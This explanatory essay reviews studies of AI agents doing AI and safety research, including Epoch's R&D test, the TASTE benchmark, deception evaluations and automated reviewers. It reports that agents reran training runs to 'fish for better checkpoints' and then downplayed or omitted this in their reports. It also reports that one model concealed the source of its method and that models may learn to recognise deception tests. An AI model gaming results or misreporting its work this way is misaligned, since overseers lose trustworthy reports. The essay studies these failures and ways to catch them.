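The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same weaknesses on one of the questions, so the weaknesses were not specific to one model or scaffold. The researchers disagree about whether the cause is a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning or a tendency to stick to early beliefs.

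### Claiming progress that was only noise

In another test, agents had to raise a score without a ready-made method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

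Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but its method slowed training. Adjusted for training time, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Their records show that they knew this would exaggerate their results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's report omitted its own. Both reports also overstated how original the methods were.

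These agents noticed that their methods weren't working. They also saw the same method score differently from run to run, which was evidence that a small improvement might mean nothing. But they used this variation to raise their scores when they should have reported it as a reason for doubt. Training an agent to detect anomalies would not fix this, because the agent must also be willing to report an anomaly that makes its own work look worse.

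Epoch also tested two newer models that had probably encountered the SDPO paper in training. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. If it remembered that the technique had worked, its own failure was the anomaly, a likely explanation was a mistake in its code or settings, and checking for one would have been more sensible than giving up. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its report did not mention where the idea came from.

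The latest models may be better at recognising when their tools are wrong. Jack Clark describes a test in which an agent studies how heat passes through an unknown material. The agent has a simulator and can design four experiments. The simulator may leave out a real effect, such as heat escaping through the sides of the sample, and the agent is not told. At default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 gave reliable answers when the simulator left out a real effect. The Claude 5.5 models did so only at their highest reasoning setting.

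This is a better sign than the near-total failure of most models in LongChang, though the agent in the heat test had to give error ranges for its answers, which may have encouraged it to question the simulator. Models' abilities are also changing so quickly that any result from the summer of 2026 is a poor guide to what they can do by winter. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

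### Judging which safety research is worth doing

Research taste is skill at judging which questions and proposals are worth the effort. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models have it for AI safety. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, the model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, based on questions that might have motivated real projects. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each group of proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

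Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, which is about chance. After discussion, the preferences they held with strong confidence matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised estimated agreement to 77%. They use this figure as the human benchmark.

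Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the other models were close to chance. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even Fable's result is only weak evidence of skill. Fable's accuracy rose with reasoning effort, though, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

Fable also seems to have been weak at comparing proposals that answered the same question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so to average 60% overall, it must have scored only about 23% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. An agent with this bias might prefer a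 project that fits its assignment to one that would show the assignment was misguided.

In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the humans could discuss their judgments while the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgments. Another reader estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion.

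Nobody carried out the proposals, so agreement with researchers shows only that a model can predict which ones they like. Such a model could still save researchers time by screening ideas. But the filtering also removes pairs on which researchers were unsure, which may include some of the most valuable judgments. Before 2025, most reviewers might have given a low score to a proposal to ask a model trained on insecure code for its views on humanity.

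*TastyBench* is based on a different question: whether a model can predict, before anyone tries an approach, that it will produce insights or improvements. A test based on results could reward a model for being right when most experts are wrong. But the value of some safety research takes years to become clear, and some concerns future systems, so nobody can check the answers yet. Expert opinion may then be the best standard available, even if the experts often disagree.

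### Whether to start with what can be measured

Chen and colleagues argue that known failures are a comparatively safe place to start automating alignment research. A benchmark measures whether a fix works, so the outcome doesn't depend on a person's fallible judgment. Researchers' time also limits progress on these failures, and an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid its human researchers.

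They contrast this with the harder tasks discussed in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). In that paper, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on work that people cannot supervise well, because flawed human judgment lets its errors go unnoticed.

The two positions are compatible for small models and well-tested benchmarks. Their disagreement matters more when deciding how far to extend automation. Agents could soon remove much of the danger if most of it comes from failures that researchers can already measure. But if it comes mainly from failures that nobody has identified, or that a capable model can hide during tests, better scores could give people false confidence.

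Deciding whether a benchmark measures the right thing also takes judgment. A model that scores better on deception tests may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise such tests. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by using several benchmarks, including one the agents never see, and open-ended audits. They found that gains from improving a model on only one benchmark did not generalise. People still have to decide whether these tests together cover the danger.

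*Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests using automated researchers to improve evaluation methods. They could work on making models' reasoning more transparent, for example, or on detecting models that pretend to be aligned. Researchers could train faults into models and score a new method by how many of the faults it finds, which would make part of this otherwise unmeasurable work measurable. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and people can plant only faults they have thought of.

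### What one missed anomaly does to a safety conclusion

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model would deceive users in some situations. An agent runs an evaluation that catches a deceptive model 95% of the time. However, there is a 10% chance that the evaluation software has a fault that lets every model pass. If the model is deceptive, the probability that it passes is

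0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

A model that isn't deceptive always passes. The chance that a model that passes is deceptive is therefore

(0.2 × 0.145) / (0.2 × 0.145 + 0.8) ≈ 3.5%

Now suppose the agent sees that the model gave the same short answer to hundreds of different scenarios. This might raise the chance of a fault from 10% to 60%, and the chance that the model is deceptive would then be about 13%. An agent that overlooked the repeated answers would report a risk of 3.5%, even though all its statements about the scores might be true.

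| Evidence that the model passed | Chance that it is deceptive |
|---|---|
| One evaluation | 3.5% |
| Ten runs of that evaluation with the same software | 2.4% |
| Two different evaluations with no shared faults | 0.5% |
| One evaluation, with an anomaly that suggests a fault | 13% |

Running the same evaluation ten times hardly helps because, like OPERA's two measurements, all ten runs could share one fault. Agents can easily repeat an evaluation, but several copies of one model may also overlook the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

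A mistake that makes a model look safe is also harder to discover than many mistakes in other AI research. Users will soon notice if an agent has overstated how well a model writes code, because the code will fail. But if the agent wrongly concludes that a model is honest, people may see no problem until the model deceives someone about something important, and perhaps not even then. If the company uses that model to check other models, the mistake will affect those checks too.

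### What reviewers can catch

Human reviewers can catch a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, as Nguyen did, or notice that a result is impossible. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* includes a figure showing which models had memorised certain papers. A reader commented that the figure showed Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorised a paper released that December. The reader also found it suspicious that Haiku had apparently memorised something that the far more capable Fable had not. The reader needed only the figure and some knowledge of the models' release dates to spot this.

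Automated reviewers are improving quickly at finding errors of known kinds. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors these reviewers detect in studies that evaluate public policies. The best models found about 30% in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026. The 99% comes from tests with one error per paper, taken from a list of defects the researchers had written in advance. A reviewer that finds nearly all of these could still miss something that isn't on the list.

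Reviewers also need to see the files behind a paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer cannot be trusted by itself if it reads only the paper, and that also reviewing the underlying files reveals further failures. In Lee and colleagues' study of 135 AI-written papers, a common defect was a mismatch between the paper and its code. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that only three of the nine agents produced any submission that passed the integrity check.

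Reviewers can't evaluate an observation the agent left out of its records or an experiment it never thought to run. Even a complete record can mislead, since an agent's work may look careful when its answer doesn't depend on the data. Reviewers would have to examine some of the raw outputs themselves, or ask a second model an open-ended question about them and have it report directly to a person.

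Human time will limit how much of the agents' work people can review. Spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study would take one person about 40 weeks and cost about $240,000 at the study's rates, under which an hour of review costs as much as 37 hours of an agent's work. Reviewers will have to choose what to examine, and if they choose based on the agents' own reports, they are least likely to look at the anomalies that the agents missed.

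A company could estimate how often this happens by secretly planting faults in the data and software that its agents use. If an agent reported 12 of 20 planted faults, the company would have good reason to think the agent was missing many natural ones too. The company would also need to include work with no planted faults, because an agent that flagged everything would find all 20 but be of little use to reviewers with little time.
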